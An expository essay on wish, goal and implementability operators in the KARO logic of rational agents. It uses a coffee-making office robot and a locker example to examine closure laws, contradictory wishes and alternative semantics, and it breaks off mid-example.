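# Wish, Goal and Intention Operators in Logics of Rational Agents

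## Knowledge, action and ability: what the operators are built on

A logic of rational agents is a formal language for describing what an agent knows, what it can do, what it wants and what it has committed to. Each of these has an operator, a symbol that turns a sentence such as "there is coffee" into a longer one such as "the robot knows that there is coffee". A mathematical model determines the circumstances in which the longer sentence is true. Computer scientists at Utrecht University developed one such logic, KARO, in the 1990s. Its name stands for Knowledge, Ability, Result and Opportunity.

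*Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, gives two reasons for describing agents in a formal language. The first is that agent programs were already used in air-traffic control and spacecraft control, where reliability matters, and tests alone can never guarantee that such a program behaves properly. The second is that most people have their own idea of what it means to know something or be able to do something, so anyone who ascribes knowledge or ability to a program should first define those terms. Van Linder et al. want to describe robots and software. They think people are far more complex and probably need more complicated descriptions.

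A single operator for "the agent wants p" has to treat very different cases alike. Suppose a service robot in an office building likes coffee to be ready, the heating to be on and the lift to work. There is no coffee yet, the heating is already on, and the robot does not know how to repair the broken lift. In some sense it wants all three things, but only the coffee gives it anything to do. If every outcome it likes also includes a mess on the counter, it is unclear whether it wants the mess too. In *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek add that an agent has to choose among the things it likes, because they may contradict one another or exceed its resources. They think an adequate logic should represent that choice, so they start from wishes and define goals and commitments step by step on top of them.

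### How KARO developed

The first version was *A Logic of Capabilities*, an extended abstract written in January 1993 by van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, then at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. It put knowledge, actions and abilities into one language. A conference paper with the same title followed in 1994. Wishes, goals and commitments came next, in material the three presented at workshops in 1995 and 1996. The fullest early statements are Utrecht reports of 1997, including the report on motivational attitudes and an overview by the same three, *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, which sets the same ideas beside the group's work on how agents revise their beliefs. Their paper *A logical approach to the dynamics of commitments* appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1999.

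Many readers now meet KARO in *BDI Logics* (2015), a handbook chapter by Meyer, Broersen and Herzig that surveys logics of belief, desire and intention, beginning with the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. The chapter renames the wish operator W as D, for desire, and "implementability" as "realisability". For simplicity, it also leaves out the agent's selection among its wishes, and mentions this only in a footnote. The omission is a larger change than the renaming, because the 1997 definition of a goal relies heavily on selection.

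Every version of KARO starts with a logic of action. It extends dynamic logic, which computer scientists devised for reasoning about what programs do. Robert Moore had already combined a version of dynamic logic with a logic of knowledge, and van Linder and colleagues credit his work. They argue that acting is what makes something an agent, so a logic of agents should start with action and add wants later.

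### States and knowledge

A possible world, or state, is a complete way things could be at a moment, so every formula is either true or false in it. One state is the actual one. Others are ways the world might be for all the agent knows, or ways it would become if someone acted. A model contains a set of states. For some attitudes, such as knowledge and wishing, it also contains an accessibility relation, which links a state to the states that matter for that attitude.

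For knowledge, the relation links a state to every state the agent cannot tell apart from it. The formula Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true in a state exactly when φ is true in all the states linked to it. The idea comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In Jan van Eijck's summary, knowing a fact is being able to distinguish the states where it is true from the states where it is false. If the robot has not checked the lift, it cannot rule out a state in which the lift works or one in which the lift is broken, so it does not know whether the lift works. Learning that the lift is broken rules out the states in which it works, and in general an agent knows more as fewer states remain accessible.

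KARO requires the relation for K to be an equivalence relation, which means that the states fall into separate clusters and the agent cannot distinguish any two states within a cluster. Three familiar principles follow:

- Whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ), because the actual state belongs to its own cluster.
- If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ (Kφ → KKφ), because the accessible states are the same from anywhere in the cluster.
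- If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ), for the same reason.

Logicians call the resulting system S5. The third principle is a strong assumption about people, who often don't realize what they don't know, but it is standard in computer science.

K is also a normal modal operator, meaning that Kφ is true just in case φ holds in all accessible states. If φ and "if φ then ψ" both hold in every accessible state, then so does ψ, so an agent that knows the first two also knows the third. Logical truths hold in every state, so the agent knows all of them. Whatever the accessibility relation, the agent's knowledge is therefore closed under logical consequence, which no person's knowledge is. Van Linder and colleagues think this idealisation fits the information in a database and is defensible for an artificial agent. They worry more about the same closure in an operator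 for wanting.

### Actions, results and opportunities

An action in KARO is a move from one state to another. Atomic actions are deterministic, meaning that a given agent doing a given action in a given state can end up in at most one state. If there is no such state, the agent has no opportunity to do the action there.

Anything true in the new state counts as a result of the action. Van Linder and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, and acknowledge simplifying it by ignoring the possibility that something other than the action brought the fact about. One odd consequence is that if the heating was on before the robot made coffee and is still on afterwards, "the heating is on" is a result of making coffee.

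The language has two kinds of formula for the results of actions. The formula ⟨do(α)⟩φ means that the agent has the opportunity to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. The formula [do(α)]φ is weaker: it means that φ will be true afterwards if the opportunity exists. If the coffee machine is unplugged, the agent has no opportunity to brew, so [do(brew)]φ is true for every φ, whether φ says that there is coffee or that there is none, and ⟨do(brew)⟩φ is false for every φ.

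Four constructions familiar from programming build complex actions from atomic ones. An agent can do one action after another, do one or another depending on a condition, repeat an action while a condition holds, or confirm that a formula is true. Confirming φ succeeds if φ is true and fails otherwise, but it gives the agent no information, unlike an ordinary test such as an eye test.

All four constructions preserve determinism. Meyer and colleagues remark that complex actions are deterministic whenever atomic ones are, but this does not quite hold for the language of their own chapter, which also includes free choice between two actions. "Brew coffee or sound the alarm" has two possible outcomes, so ⟨do(α)⟩φ would mean only that φ holds in one of them. The robot would then count as having a way to get coffee even though the same action might set off the alarm instead. The 1997 language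 avoids this problem because it has no free choice.

### Ability

Opportunity depends on circumstances, while ability in KARO comprises an agent's physical, mental and moral capacities, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A cook without a kitchen has the ability to make dinner but not the opportunity, and someone in a well-stocked kitchen who has never learnt to cook has the opportunity but not the ability. Van Linder and colleagues also require abilities to be reliable, meaning that an agent with the ability can take the opportunity every time it arises.

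The formula Aα means that the agent is able to do α. The model lists the atomic actions each agent is able to do in each state, without using an accessibility relation, and rules extend the list to complex actions. Some of these extensions have odd results. For example, an agent that can scratch its nose is able, on a Tuesday, to perform the action "jump over the moon if it is Wednesday, otherwise scratch your nose". The paper accepts this result and points out that it does not imply that the agent can jump over the moon on Wednesday.

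Ability is harder to define for sequences of actions. An agent should count as able to do α and then β if it is able to do α now and will be able to do β in the resulting state. But without an opportunity for α, there is no resulting state. A caged lion, for example, is able to eat a zebra but never has the opportunity. Under one convention, an agent has every ability in the missing state, so the lion is able to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon. Under the opposite convention, it has no abilities there, so the lion is unable to eat a zebra and then do nothing. Both answers are wrong, as van Linder and colleagues concede. The Utrecht group did not settle on either convention; the overview by van der Hoek and colleagues adopts the first, and the report on motivational attitudes adopts the second. The choice does not affect the notion that matters for goals, which requires both ability and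 opportunity, because the conventions differ only when an opportunity is missing.

### Practical possibility and Can

That notion is practical possibility. It relates an action to a result:

PracPoss(α, φ) = ⟨do(α)⟩φ ∧ Aα

In words, the agent has the opportunity to do α, φ will be true afterwards, and the agent is able to do α. The lion has no practical possibility of eating a zebra and then flying to the moon, or of eating a zebra and then resting, which is the correct result.

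An agent may have a practical possibility without suspecting it, and then nobody should expect the agent to act on it. KARO therefore adds two predicates for the agent's own view of the matter:

Can(α, φ) = K PracPoss(α, φ)

Cannot(α, φ) = K ¬PracPoss(α, φ)

An agent that does not know whether α would work neither Can nor Cannot bring about φ by doing α. Van Linder and colleagues suggest that such knowledge, perhaps in a weaker form that allows for uncertainty, underlies everything a rational agent does. That seems too strong, since people often try a key in a lock to see whether it turns. Van Linder and colleagues set such experiments aside.

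Can inherits some features from K. If an agent Can bring about both φ and ψ by doing α, then it Can bring about each of them by doing α. If it Can bring about φ by doing α and knows that φ will be accompanied by ψ, then it Can also bring about ψ by doing α. For example, a robot that Can brew and knows that brewing makes a mess Can also make a mess.

An agent Can reach φ by doing α and then β exactly when it knows now that α will put it in a position where β is practically possible and leads to φ. But it may no longer know this after doing α. Keeping that knowledge requires α to be what van Linder and colleagues call accordant: whatever the agent knows beforehand will be true after the action, it also knows afterwards. Confirming is not accordant in general. Suppose an agent cannot tell a state where p and q are both true from one where both are false. It knows that if confirming p succeeds,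 q is true. In the state where both are true, confirming p succeeds, but the agent still does not know q because a confirmation gives it no information. Van Linder and colleagues regard accordance as a property of selected actions and do not expect it to hold generally in the "lively world of human agents".

### Actions that change the agent

Brewing coffee changes facts about the kitchen, whereas choosing to pursue coffee changes only something about the robot. Ordinary dynamic logic has no place for actions like choosing, because it treats an action as a move between states within a fixed model. Van Linder and colleagues let actions operate on a pair consisting of a model and a state. Brewing changes only the state, while selecting a wish, or making or dropping a commitment, changes only the part of the model that records the agent's choices or its agenda. Belief change works in a similar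 way, because an observation leaves the facts the same but reduces the number of states the agent considers possible.

The language also does not allow these special actions to be nested. A robot may commit itself to brewing coffee, but there is no formula for the robot being committed to committing itself to something, because the language's designers could not see what that would mean.

### The coffee robot

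The office robot is a convenient test model. Five letters describe its world: c for "coffee is ready", m for "there is a mess", h for "the heating is on", r for "the lift is in working order", and a for "the alarm is sounding". The robot has three atomic actions, each of which changes only what the table shows.

| State | c | m | h | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | false | false | true | false | false |
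| After brewing coffee | true | true | true | false | false |
| After sounding the alarm | false | false | true | false | true |
| After repairing the lift | false | false | true | true | false |
| The only state the robot finds desirable | true | true | true | true | false |

The robot has the ability and the opportunity to brew coffee and to sound the alarm. It lacks the ability to repair the lift but has the opportunity, since nothing in its surroundings prevents a repair and a repair would lead to a state where r is true. Its list of selected formulas contains c and h.

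PracPoss(brew, c) is true. So are PracPoss(brew, m) and PracPoss(brew, h), because brewing also results in mess and heating. PracPoss(alarm, a) is true as well. PracPoss(repair, r) is false only because the agent lacks the ability to do the repair.

If the robot can tell its present state from every other, it knows all this, and Can agrees with PracPoss throughout. Now add a state that differs from the present one only in that the water tank is empty and brewing leads to no further state, and suppose the robot cannot see into the tank. Brewing in the present state would still produce coffee, so PracPoss(brew, c) remains true. But the robot no longer knows this, so Can(brew, c) is false, and so is Cannot(brew, c).

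Four operators for wanting are built on this base. The wish operator W is evaluated over the states the agent finds desirable, regardless of what the agent can do. Implementability, written ◇, covers whatever the agent could bring about by some series of actions, desirable or not. The selection operator C applies to the formulas the agent has chosen, which are given by a plain list rather than an accessibility relation. The goal operator combines these three and also requires that the formula is not yet true.

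## The wish operator

The clause for the wish operator, W, has the same form as the clause for K, with the states the agent finds desirable in place of the states it cannot tell apart:

Wφ is true in a state s if and only if φ is true in every state that the agent finds desirable from s.

The coffee robot's only desirable state has coffee, a mess, heating, a working lift and no alarm, so Wc, Wm, Wh, Wr and W¬a are all true, and Wa is false. The robot wishes for a mess, for heating although it is already on, and for a working lift although the robot cannot repair one.

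Van Linder and colleagues put conditions on the relation for K but none on the relation for W. The present state may or may not be among the desirable ones, so Wφ implies neither φ nor ¬φ. An agent may also have a wish without knowing it. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish two states. In the first, it finds only states with coffee desirable, and in the second, only states without coffee. In the first state it wishes for coffee without knowing that it does.

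The language restricts W to formulas about facts, knowledge, actions and abilities, which excludes formulas about wishes, selections or commitments. The robot can wish to know whether the lift works, but no formula expresses a wish to have a different wish. In *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, Schmidt and Tishkovsky drop this restriction in a logic based on KARO but keep the same clause for W.

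### Why wishes come first

In other logics of the time, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff took desires and intentions as basic, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took goals, and Yoav Shoham formalised only commitments. Van Linder and colleagues think that goals, intentions and commitments all come from something more fundamental, and they cite psychology in support. Aristotle held that the most basic human motive is the pursuit of knowledge, while Freud named two, libido and aggression. Van Linder and colleagues do not choose between these views. They expect that very advanced artificial agents, built to behave like people, would need human motives, and that a program assisting a user could adopt the user's. They assume only that every agent has some fundamental motivational attitude.

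This seems a weak argument for W. It supports the idea that goals have a source, but gives no reason to think that the source is structured as a set of desirable states. Their other reason is stronger. They want the logic to represent practical reasoning, in which an agent starts from things it would like to be the case and concludes that it should do something. The agent has to choose along the way, so there must be things it likes before it has chosen any of them. These need not be consistent with each other or achievable. Van Linder and colleagues remark that people's wishes almost always conflict.

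### Seven closure laws

W is a normal modal operator, so it has the same closure properties as K. Van Linder and colleagues list seven laws that an operator X might obey and call them problems of logical omniscience, after the corresponding problems in logics of knowledge. In the table, ⊨ φ means that φ is valid (true in every state of every model).

| Law | In symbols | In words, if X is wishing |
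|---|---|---|
| LO1 | ⊨ (Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ)) → Xψ | An agent that wishes for φ and for "if φ then ψ" also wishes for ψ. |
| LO2 | If ⊨ φ, then ⊨ Xφ | An agent wishes for every logical truth. |
| LO3 | If ⊨ φ → ψ, then ⊨ Xφ → Xψ | An agent wishes for everything that follows logically from one of its wishes. |
| LO4 | If ⊨ φ ↔ ψ, then ⊨ Xφ ↔ Xψ | An agent that wishes for φ also wishes for anything logically equivalent to φ. |
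| LO5 | ⊨ (Xφ ∧ Xψ) → X(φ ∧ ψ) | An agent that wishes for two things wishes for them together. |
| LO6 | ⊨ Xφ → X(φ ∨ ψ) | An agent that wishes for φ also wishes for "φ or ψ", whatever ψ is. |
| LO7 | ⊨ ¬(Xφ ∧ X¬φ) | An agent never wishes for something and for its opposite. |

LO1 and LO3 make up the side-effect problem. Someone who wants a tooth repaired does not generally want the pain that comes with the repair. LO2 is the transference problem, in which the agent wants whatever is inevitable. Van Linder and colleagues give the example of the sun rising in the east, which hardly anyone desires.

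They call LO5 the problem of unrestricted combining. A person may like a peanut butter sandwich and a Camembert sandwich, but not a sandwich with both. LO6 is the problem of unrestricted weakening, a special case of LO3, because "φ or ψ" follows logically from φ. Their example is an agent that wants to be painted green but has no desire to be either green or crushed under a steamroller. This resembles Ross's paradox in the logic of obligation, where a duty to post a letter seems to create a duty to post it or burn it.

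Van Linder and colleagues see little harm in LO4 and think it might even be desirable for a sufficiently rational agent. They want LO7 to hold for goals but not for wishes, because an agent can have contradictory wishes, but trying to fulfil them at the same time is hardly rational.

W obeys the first six laws, and the proofs are short:

- **LO1 and LO2:** these hold for the same reasons as they do for K.
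- **LO3:** if "if φ then ψ" is valid, the agent wishes for it by LO2, and LO1 then leads from Wφ to Wψ.
- **LO4:** this is LO3 applied in both directions.
- **LO5:** if φ holds in every desirable state and ψ does too, then so does "φ and ψ".
- **LO6:** if φ holds in every desirable state, so does "φ or ψ".

The dental example does not quite fit these laws. Pain does not follow logically from dental treatment, so LO3 does not apply. LO1 applies only if the patient also wishes for "if there is treatment, there is pain", which requires that no desirable state contains painless treatment. But the relation for W does not depend on what the patient believes or what dentists can do, so the patient can find painless treatment desirable. The sunrise example has the same weakness, since it is not a logical truth that the sun rises in the east.

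We can therefore remove the robot's wish for a mess by adding a second desirable state, identical to the first except that the counter is clean. Coffee is ready in both states, so Wc is still true. Wm and W¬m are both false, because one desirable state has a mess and the other does not. The robot now wishes for coffee and has no wish either way about the mess, even though it knows that brewing makes one. Whether the robot wishes for such a side effect depends on which states the modeller counts as desirable. No choice of desirable states can remove a strictly logical consequence, however. If the robot wishes for coffee and heating, it also wishes for coffee, because every state with both is a state with coffee.

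The sandwich example is harder to repair. Suppose some desirable states have a peanut butter sandwich, the rest have a Camembert sandwich, and none have both. The agent wishes for "peanut butter or Camembert", but for neither filling alone, because neither is in every desirable state. If it wished for each, every desirable state would have both. W represents what all the desirable states have in common, which can leave out things the agent likes.

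### Contradictory wishes

LO7 is the only law that W does not satisfy. To show that it fails, van Linder and colleagues take a state from which the agent finds no state desirable. Every formula then holds in all the desirable states, because there are none in which it could fail. So Wφ and W¬φ are both true for every φ.

This is the only kind of counterexample. Suppose that Wp and W¬p are both true in some state. By LO5 the agent wishes for "p and not p":

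Wp ∧ W¬p → W(p ∧ ¬p)

A contradiction implies every formula, so (p ∧ ¬p) → q is valid for any q. By LO3,

W(p ∧ ¬p) → Wq

An agent with one pair of contradictory wishes therefore wishes for everything. The truth clause leads to the same conclusion, since a desirable state would have to make p both true and false, which is impossible. Contradictory wishes occur exactly when the agent finds no state desirable.

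The overview by van der Hoek and colleagues lists all seven laws as valid for normal modal operators. This is wrong for LO7, which holds only if every state has at least one accessible state. Rao and Georgeff impose that condition on goals, which makes an agent's goals consistent. KARO does not impose it on wishes, and the handbook version by Meyer and colleagues also leaves the relation for desire unconstrained. Schmidt and Tishkovsky give W only LO1 as an axiom and LO2 as a rule, so their system does not rule out contradictory wishes either.

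This is a poor model of ordinary conflicts of desire. Suppose someone wants to be at home this evening to rest, and also wants not to be at home, in order to see friends. If both are wishes in the sense of W, the person wishes for every outcome the language can express, including both breaking a leg and not breaking one. Such an agent finds no possible state desirable, which seems closer to despair than to a conflict between two desires. If people's wishes almost always conflict, as van Linder and colleagues think, then most people would wish for everything most of the time.

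The modeller could instead make some states in which the person is at home desirable, and some in which they are with friends. This avoids the explosion but loses the conflict, because neither Wp nor W¬p is true. The same is true of a person who does not care where they spend the evening. W therefore cannot represent a person who has two opposed wishes without also representing them as wishing for everything.

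The wish operator W handles conflicts over resources better. Suppose the robot has enough power left to make coffee or to warm the building, but not both. A state with coffee and a warm building is still possible in principle, so the robot can find it desirable and wish for both. The robot cannot bring that state about, but W does not depend on the robot's abilities.

### Are wishes too passive to do harm?

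W obeys six laws that van Linder and colleagues mostly dislike, but they do not regard this as a serious problem because they take wishes to be implicit and passive. "Implicit" is Levesque's term, originally for beliefs. An agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its explicit beliefs, whether or not it has ever thought of it. "Passive", which they take from Castelfranchi and colleagues, means that a wish on its own does not influence what the agent does. An agent makes some of its wishes explicit and active by selecting them, and only then can they become goals. The laws that caused trouble for wishes fail for goals. Van der Hoek and colleagues make the same point more briefly when they write that wishes "only play a subsidiary role" on the way to goals.

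Part of this defence seems right. If Wφ means only "φ is part of the world as the agent would like it", we should expect the closure laws to hold. The robot's ideal world, as originally described, includes a messy counter. The steamroller example is no longer a problem either, because "green or crushed" is true in every state where the agent is green, and this does not make being crushed more attractive. Logical truths also cause no problems later, because a goal must not yet be true, so a logical truth can never become one.

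But the model contains no explicit wishes from which the implicit ones could follow. It has only a set of desirable states, and every wish has the same standing. In the first version of the robot's model, Wr and Wm are both true, and neither r nor m is on the list of selected formulas. The robot likes the working lift, and the mess only happens to accompany it, but neither W nor the list represents this difference. Implicit belief usually comes with a separate notion of explicit belief. The nearest counterpart here is selection, but an agent can surely like something explicitly without having chosen to pursue it.

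The claim that wishes are passive has a more practical weakness. Van Linder and colleagues prove that an agent has the opportunity to select exactly those formulas it wishes for. It is able to select a formula if the formula is false and the agent can bring it about. The robot wishes for a mess, there is no mess yet, and brewing would make one, so the robot can select the mess, which then becomes one of its goals. The defence succeeds to the extent that wanting coffee does not automatically give the robot the goal of making a mess, but nothing prevents the robot from adopting that goal.

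The result is worse when wishes conflict. If the robot loses its only desirable state, it wishes for everything, including the sound of the alarm. The alarm is silent and the robot can set it off, so it can select a and have a sounding alarm as a goal. No other condition on goals would prevent this, because only W concerns whether the agent would like the outcome. If the wish operator admits everything, that condition excludes nothing, so it is hard to call the operator's role subsidiary.

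The defence also depends on keeping selection in the theory. In the simplified version by Meyer and colleagues, the mess becomes a goal as soon as the robot desires it, without the robot choosing it. Schmidt and Tishkovsky leave out both goals and selections, and suggest treating wishes as first approximations of goals. The closure laws therefore matter more in their logic, which has no later stage at which an agent could sort its wishes.

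### Logics that allow more conflict

An alternative approach ranks states instead of dividing them into desirable ones and the rest. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, start from an ordering in which some states are at least as good as others. They first consider calling p desirable when every state with p is at least as good as every state without it. They prove that this is too crude when an agent has several independent desires, because the ordering can then distinguish only between satisfying all, some or none of them, so the agent could never prefer one partial success to another.

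Their own definition compares only states that agree on everything irrelevant to p. The agent desires p if, other things being equal, having p is at least as good as not having it. The desire is strict if having p is better in at least one such comparison and never worse. Suppose the robot ranks the possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. coffee and a clean counter
2. coffee and a mess
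3. no coffee and a clean counter
4. no coffee and a mess

The robot then desires coffee and also desires a clean counter. It cannot have both, since brewing makes a mess, but the ordering implies that coffee is worth the mess. With W, a modeller could make the first outcome the only desirable one, and the robot would wish for both coffee and a clean counter. But the model would give the robot no reason to prefer the second outcome to the third.

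This logic also blocks some side effects. Doyle and colleagues give an ordering in which an agent desires "p and q" but neither p nor q alone. Here p is "there is a cup under the spout" and q is "coffee is flowing". The agent most prefers having both, then neither, then a cup without coffee, and finally coffee without a cup. Coffee is an improvement only if there is a cup, so the agent does not desire it, other things being equal. Doyle and colleagues point out that many planning programs split a combined goal into its parts, which can conflict with the preferences the goal came from.

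Relative desire gives up that inference, but an agent that desires p still cannot strictly desire ¬p. Logical truths and contradictions both count as weak desires, though not as strict ones, and Doyle and colleagues leave open whether any reasonable semantics could avoid this. The sandwich example also remains awkward. If peanut butter spoils a Camembert sandwich, then peanut butter is not an improvement in every case, so the agent does not desire it. The agent instead desires that the sandwich have exactly one of the two fillings. The logic handles trade-offs between desires well, but it still cannot represent a person who is really drawn to both p and ¬p.

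Another option is to keep sets of states but use more than one relation. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2024) has one relation for the states an agent finds attractive and another for those it finds repulsive, with separate operators for attraction and repulsion. Coffee could then attract the robot while the mess repels it, without both having to fit into a single set of desirable states. The framework also derives these relations from a belief base, which is an explicit collection of formulas, whereas KARO takes its desirability relation as primitive.

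Neighbourhood semantics permits the contradiction itself. *Non-Normal Modal Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2023) credits it to Dana Scott and Richard Montague, who generalised the approach based on accessibility relations. Each state has a collection of sets of states, called its neighbourhoods, instead of a single set of accessible states. In *Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019), the operator holds of a formula at a state when the set of states where the formula is true is one of that state's neighbourhoods. For wishing, each neighbourhood would be one thing the agent wishes for.

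The neighbourhoods can now include both the set of states where p is true and the set where p is false. Their intersection is the empty set, which need not be a neighbourhood, so the agent can wish for p and for ¬p without wishing for p ∧ ¬p. LO4 still holds, because equivalent formulas are true in the same states. The other laws hold only under extra conditions on the neighbourhoods. LO5 requires the intersection of any two neighbourhoods to be a neighbourhood, and LO3 requires every set that contains a neighbourhood to be one.

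The two problems with W require giving up different laws. Abandoning LO5 and LO1 is enough to stop conflicting wishes from making the agent wish for everything. (LO1 has to go because, together with LO3, it implies LO5.) An agent could then have contradictory wishes and still wish for every logical consequence of each one. Blocking logical side effects also requires abandoning LO3, and then a wish for coffee and heating no longer implies a wish for coffee. Su and colleagues accept this result in a logic of preference that Meyer and colleagues describe. This logic avoids side effects, but an agent may prefer "p and q" without preferring p or preferring q.

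Losing that inference seems desirable in the case of the coffee and the cup, but not in most others. Neighbourhoods also explain less than desirable states do. With W, the robot wishes for coffee because every state it would like to be in has coffee, whereas with neighbourhoods it wishes for coffee because the modeller put coffee in the collection. KARO uses a list of this kind, but for what the agent has selected rather than for what it wishes.

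## The implementability operator

The wish operator takes no account of what an agent can do. That is the role of the implementability operator, ◇, which van Linder and colleagues define in terms of practical possibility:

◇φ is true in a state s if and only if PracPoss(a₁; …; aₖ, φ) is true in s for some finite sequence of atomic actions a₁, …, aₖ.

The semicolons mean "and then". For ◇φ to be true at s, there must be a sequence of actions that leads from s to a state where φ is true, and the agent must have the ability and opportunity to do each action when it comes up. Meyer and colleagues call this sequence a plan. A plan can have any finite length, and the definition doesn't measure the effort or resources it takes, so an outcome a million steps away is as implementable as one that takes a single step.

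Sequences matter because one action can make another possible. If the coffee machine is unplugged, the robot has no opportunity to brew, so PracPoss(brew, c) is false. But if the robot can plug the machine in first, ◇c is still true. An action can also give the robot a new ability. If the robot could install a program that would enable it to repair the lift, a working lift would be implementable.

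The office robot has no such program. Suppose it never becomes able to repair the lift, and it can brew coffee and sound the alarm in either order.

| Formula | Implementable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| c (coffee is ready) | yes | The robot can brew. |
| m (there is a mess) | yes | Brewing makes one. |
| h (the heating is on) | yes | It is on already and stays on while the robot brews. |
| a (the alarm is sounding) | yes | The robot can set it off. |
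| r (the lift is in working order) | no | The robot is unable to repair it, and no other action affects it. |
| c ∧ a | yes | The robot can brew and then sound the alarm. |
| c ∧ ¬m | no | Brewing always makes a mess, and the robot has no way to clean up. |

The definition leaves open whether a plan may contain no actions. If empty plans are allowed, everything already true is implementable. Otherwise nothing, not even what is already true, is implementable for an agent that cannot act, such as a robot with a flat battery. This doesn't affect goals, which cannot already be true. We assume below that every plan contains at least one action.

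The definition also mentions only atomic actions, but leaving out conditional actions and loops does not reduce what the agent can bring about. In any given state a condition is either true or false, so a conditional action, or a loop that ends, amounts to one particular sequence of atomic actions. So if φ is not yet true and an action of any kind gives the agent the practical possibility of φ, then ◇φ is true.

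### A form of reachability

The logician Maarten de Rijke pointed out to van Linder and colleagues that ◇ is a kind of "dual master modality". A master modality, written □ here, is true of φ when φ holds in every state reachable by any finite sequence of transitions. Its dual is true of φ when φ holds in at least one such state. Each can therefore define the other:

◇φ ↔ ¬□¬φ

For the robot, □φ means that φ is true in every state its own actions could lead to. □h is true because the robot cannot turn the heating off, and □¬r is true because it cannot repair the lift. Unlike a plain master modality, □ should count only transitions that the agent is able to make. The robot has the opportunity but not the ability to repair the lift, so the model contains a transition to a state where the lift works, and a plain master modality would include that state.

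◇ has its own accessibility relation, which follows from the agent's abilities and the results of its actions, so the modeller does not have to supply it. W requires a formula to hold in all desirable states, whereas ◇ requires it to hold in at least one reachable state, even if that state is otherwise undesirable. For example, having coffee would be implementable even if the only way to make it also flooded the building.

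### What follows from implementability

The seven laws that caused trouble for wishes give a different pattern for ◇:

| Law | Holds for ◇? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LO1 | no | c is implementable, and so is "if c then r", which is true after the robot sounds the alarm because there is no coffee. But r is not implementable. |
| LO2 | only if the agent can do something | Logical truths hold in every state, including any state the agent can reach. |
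| LO3 | yes | If φ is true at the end of a plan, so is everything that follows logically from φ. |
| LO4 | yes | This is LO3 in both directions. |
| LO5 | no | c and ¬m are each implementable, but c ∧ ¬m is not. |
| LO6 | yes | This is a special case of LO3. |
| LO7 | no | The robot can end up with coffee or without it. |

◇ also splits over "or", unlike W:

◇(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (◇φ ∨ ◇ψ)

For the left-to-right direction, suppose an agent has a plan for "φ or ψ". The plan ends in a state where "φ or ψ" is true. Every formula is either true or false in a state, so at least one of φ and ψ is true there, and the plan is also a plan for whichever is true. The right-to-left direction follows from LO6. An agent can wish for "peanut butter or Camembert" without wishing for either, but if it has a plan for "peanut butter or Camembert", it has a plan for at least one of them.

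The implementability operator is less natural when outcomes depend on chance. Atomic actions in the 1997 models are deterministic, so the models determine how a coin would land if the robot tossed it now. Meyer and colleagues allow atomic actions with several outcomes, so heads and tails can both be implementable from a single toss. "Implementable" then means only that the outcome might happen.

The law for "and" fails because the plan for φ may end in a different state from the plan for ψ. A weaker law does hold:

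(□φ ∧ ◇ψ) → ◇(φ ∧ ψ)

If φ will be true whatever the agent does, any plan for ψ is also a plan for both φ and ψ. For example, the robot can make coffee but cannot turn off the heating, so it can have coffee and heating together.

Under another law, φ is already implementable if the agent has the practical possibility of reaching a state where φ is implementable, because the agent can carry out one plan after the other. An agent's own actions can therefore remove implementability but never create it. Van Linder and colleagues prove that selecting a wish does not change which formulas are implementable.

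### Separately or together

Suppose the heating is off and the robot has enough power to make coffee or to warm the building, but not both. Each outcome is then implementable, but the combination is not. Van Linder and colleagues accept this, requiring only that each chosen wish be implementable individually. They add that anyone who wants joint implementability can easily formulate it. For a finite list of chosen formulas, the obvious condition would be ◇(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ).

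That condition handles the power shortage but is too strict for ordinary errands. A robot with something to do in the kitchen and something to do in the mail room cannot be in both rooms at once, so no plan ends with both formulas true. It can easily visit one and then the other. What a sensible agent needs is a plan on which each wish comes true at some point. For two wishes, this would be:

◇(φ ∧ ◇ψ) ∨ ◇(ψ ∧ ◇φ)

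The robot with two rooms to visit passes this test, and the robot that is short of power fails it. But the 1997 language has no such formula, because ◇ has the same restriction as W and cannot apply to a formula that contains ◇. Van Linder and colleagues restrict ◇ this way to avoid statements such as "it is implementable for the agent to become committed", which they find questionable. They could have excluded those statements and still allowed one ◇ inside another. Joint implementability is therefore harder to express than they suggest, at least in the form that seems most useful.

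### A locker with two possible codes

◇ describes the agent's circumstances and abilities, and the agent may know nothing about them. For the robot that could not see into its water tank, ◇c was true but K◇c was false.

An agent can also know that something is implementable without knowing how to bring it about. Suppose a locker opens with either code 1 or code 2, and a wrong entry jams the lock so that no further entry is possible. The robot can enter either code but does not know which is right.

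| Action | If the code is 1 | If the code is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 1 | The locker opens. | The lock jams. |
| Enter 2 | The lock jams. | The locker opens. |

Let o be "the locker is open" and p be "the code is 1". Each of the two states the robot considers possible has an entry that opens the locker, so ◇o is true in both, and K◇o is true. But no plain sequence of atomic actions works in both states. A sequence that begins by entering 1 fails if the code is 2, and one that begins by entering 2 fails if the code is 1, so Can(σ, o) is false for every such sequence σ.

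The example depends on the jamming. If a wrong entry did no harm and an open locker stayed open, the robot would know that entering 1 and then 2 works. With the jam, K◇o is true because each state has a successful sequence, but the sequences differ. Knowing how to open the locker would require one sequence that succeeds in both states.

So far KARO gives the right answers. But now consider this action:

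if p then enter 1 else enter 2

KARO treats a conditional action as its "then" part in states where the condition is true and as its "else" part where it is false. This rule applies to results, opportunities and abilities. The action therefore amounts to entering 1 if the code is 1 and entering 2 if the code is 2. In each case, the robot is able to enter the code, and doing so opens the locker. The robot has the practical possibility of opening the locker in both states, which is all Can requires, so the robot Can open the locker with this action.

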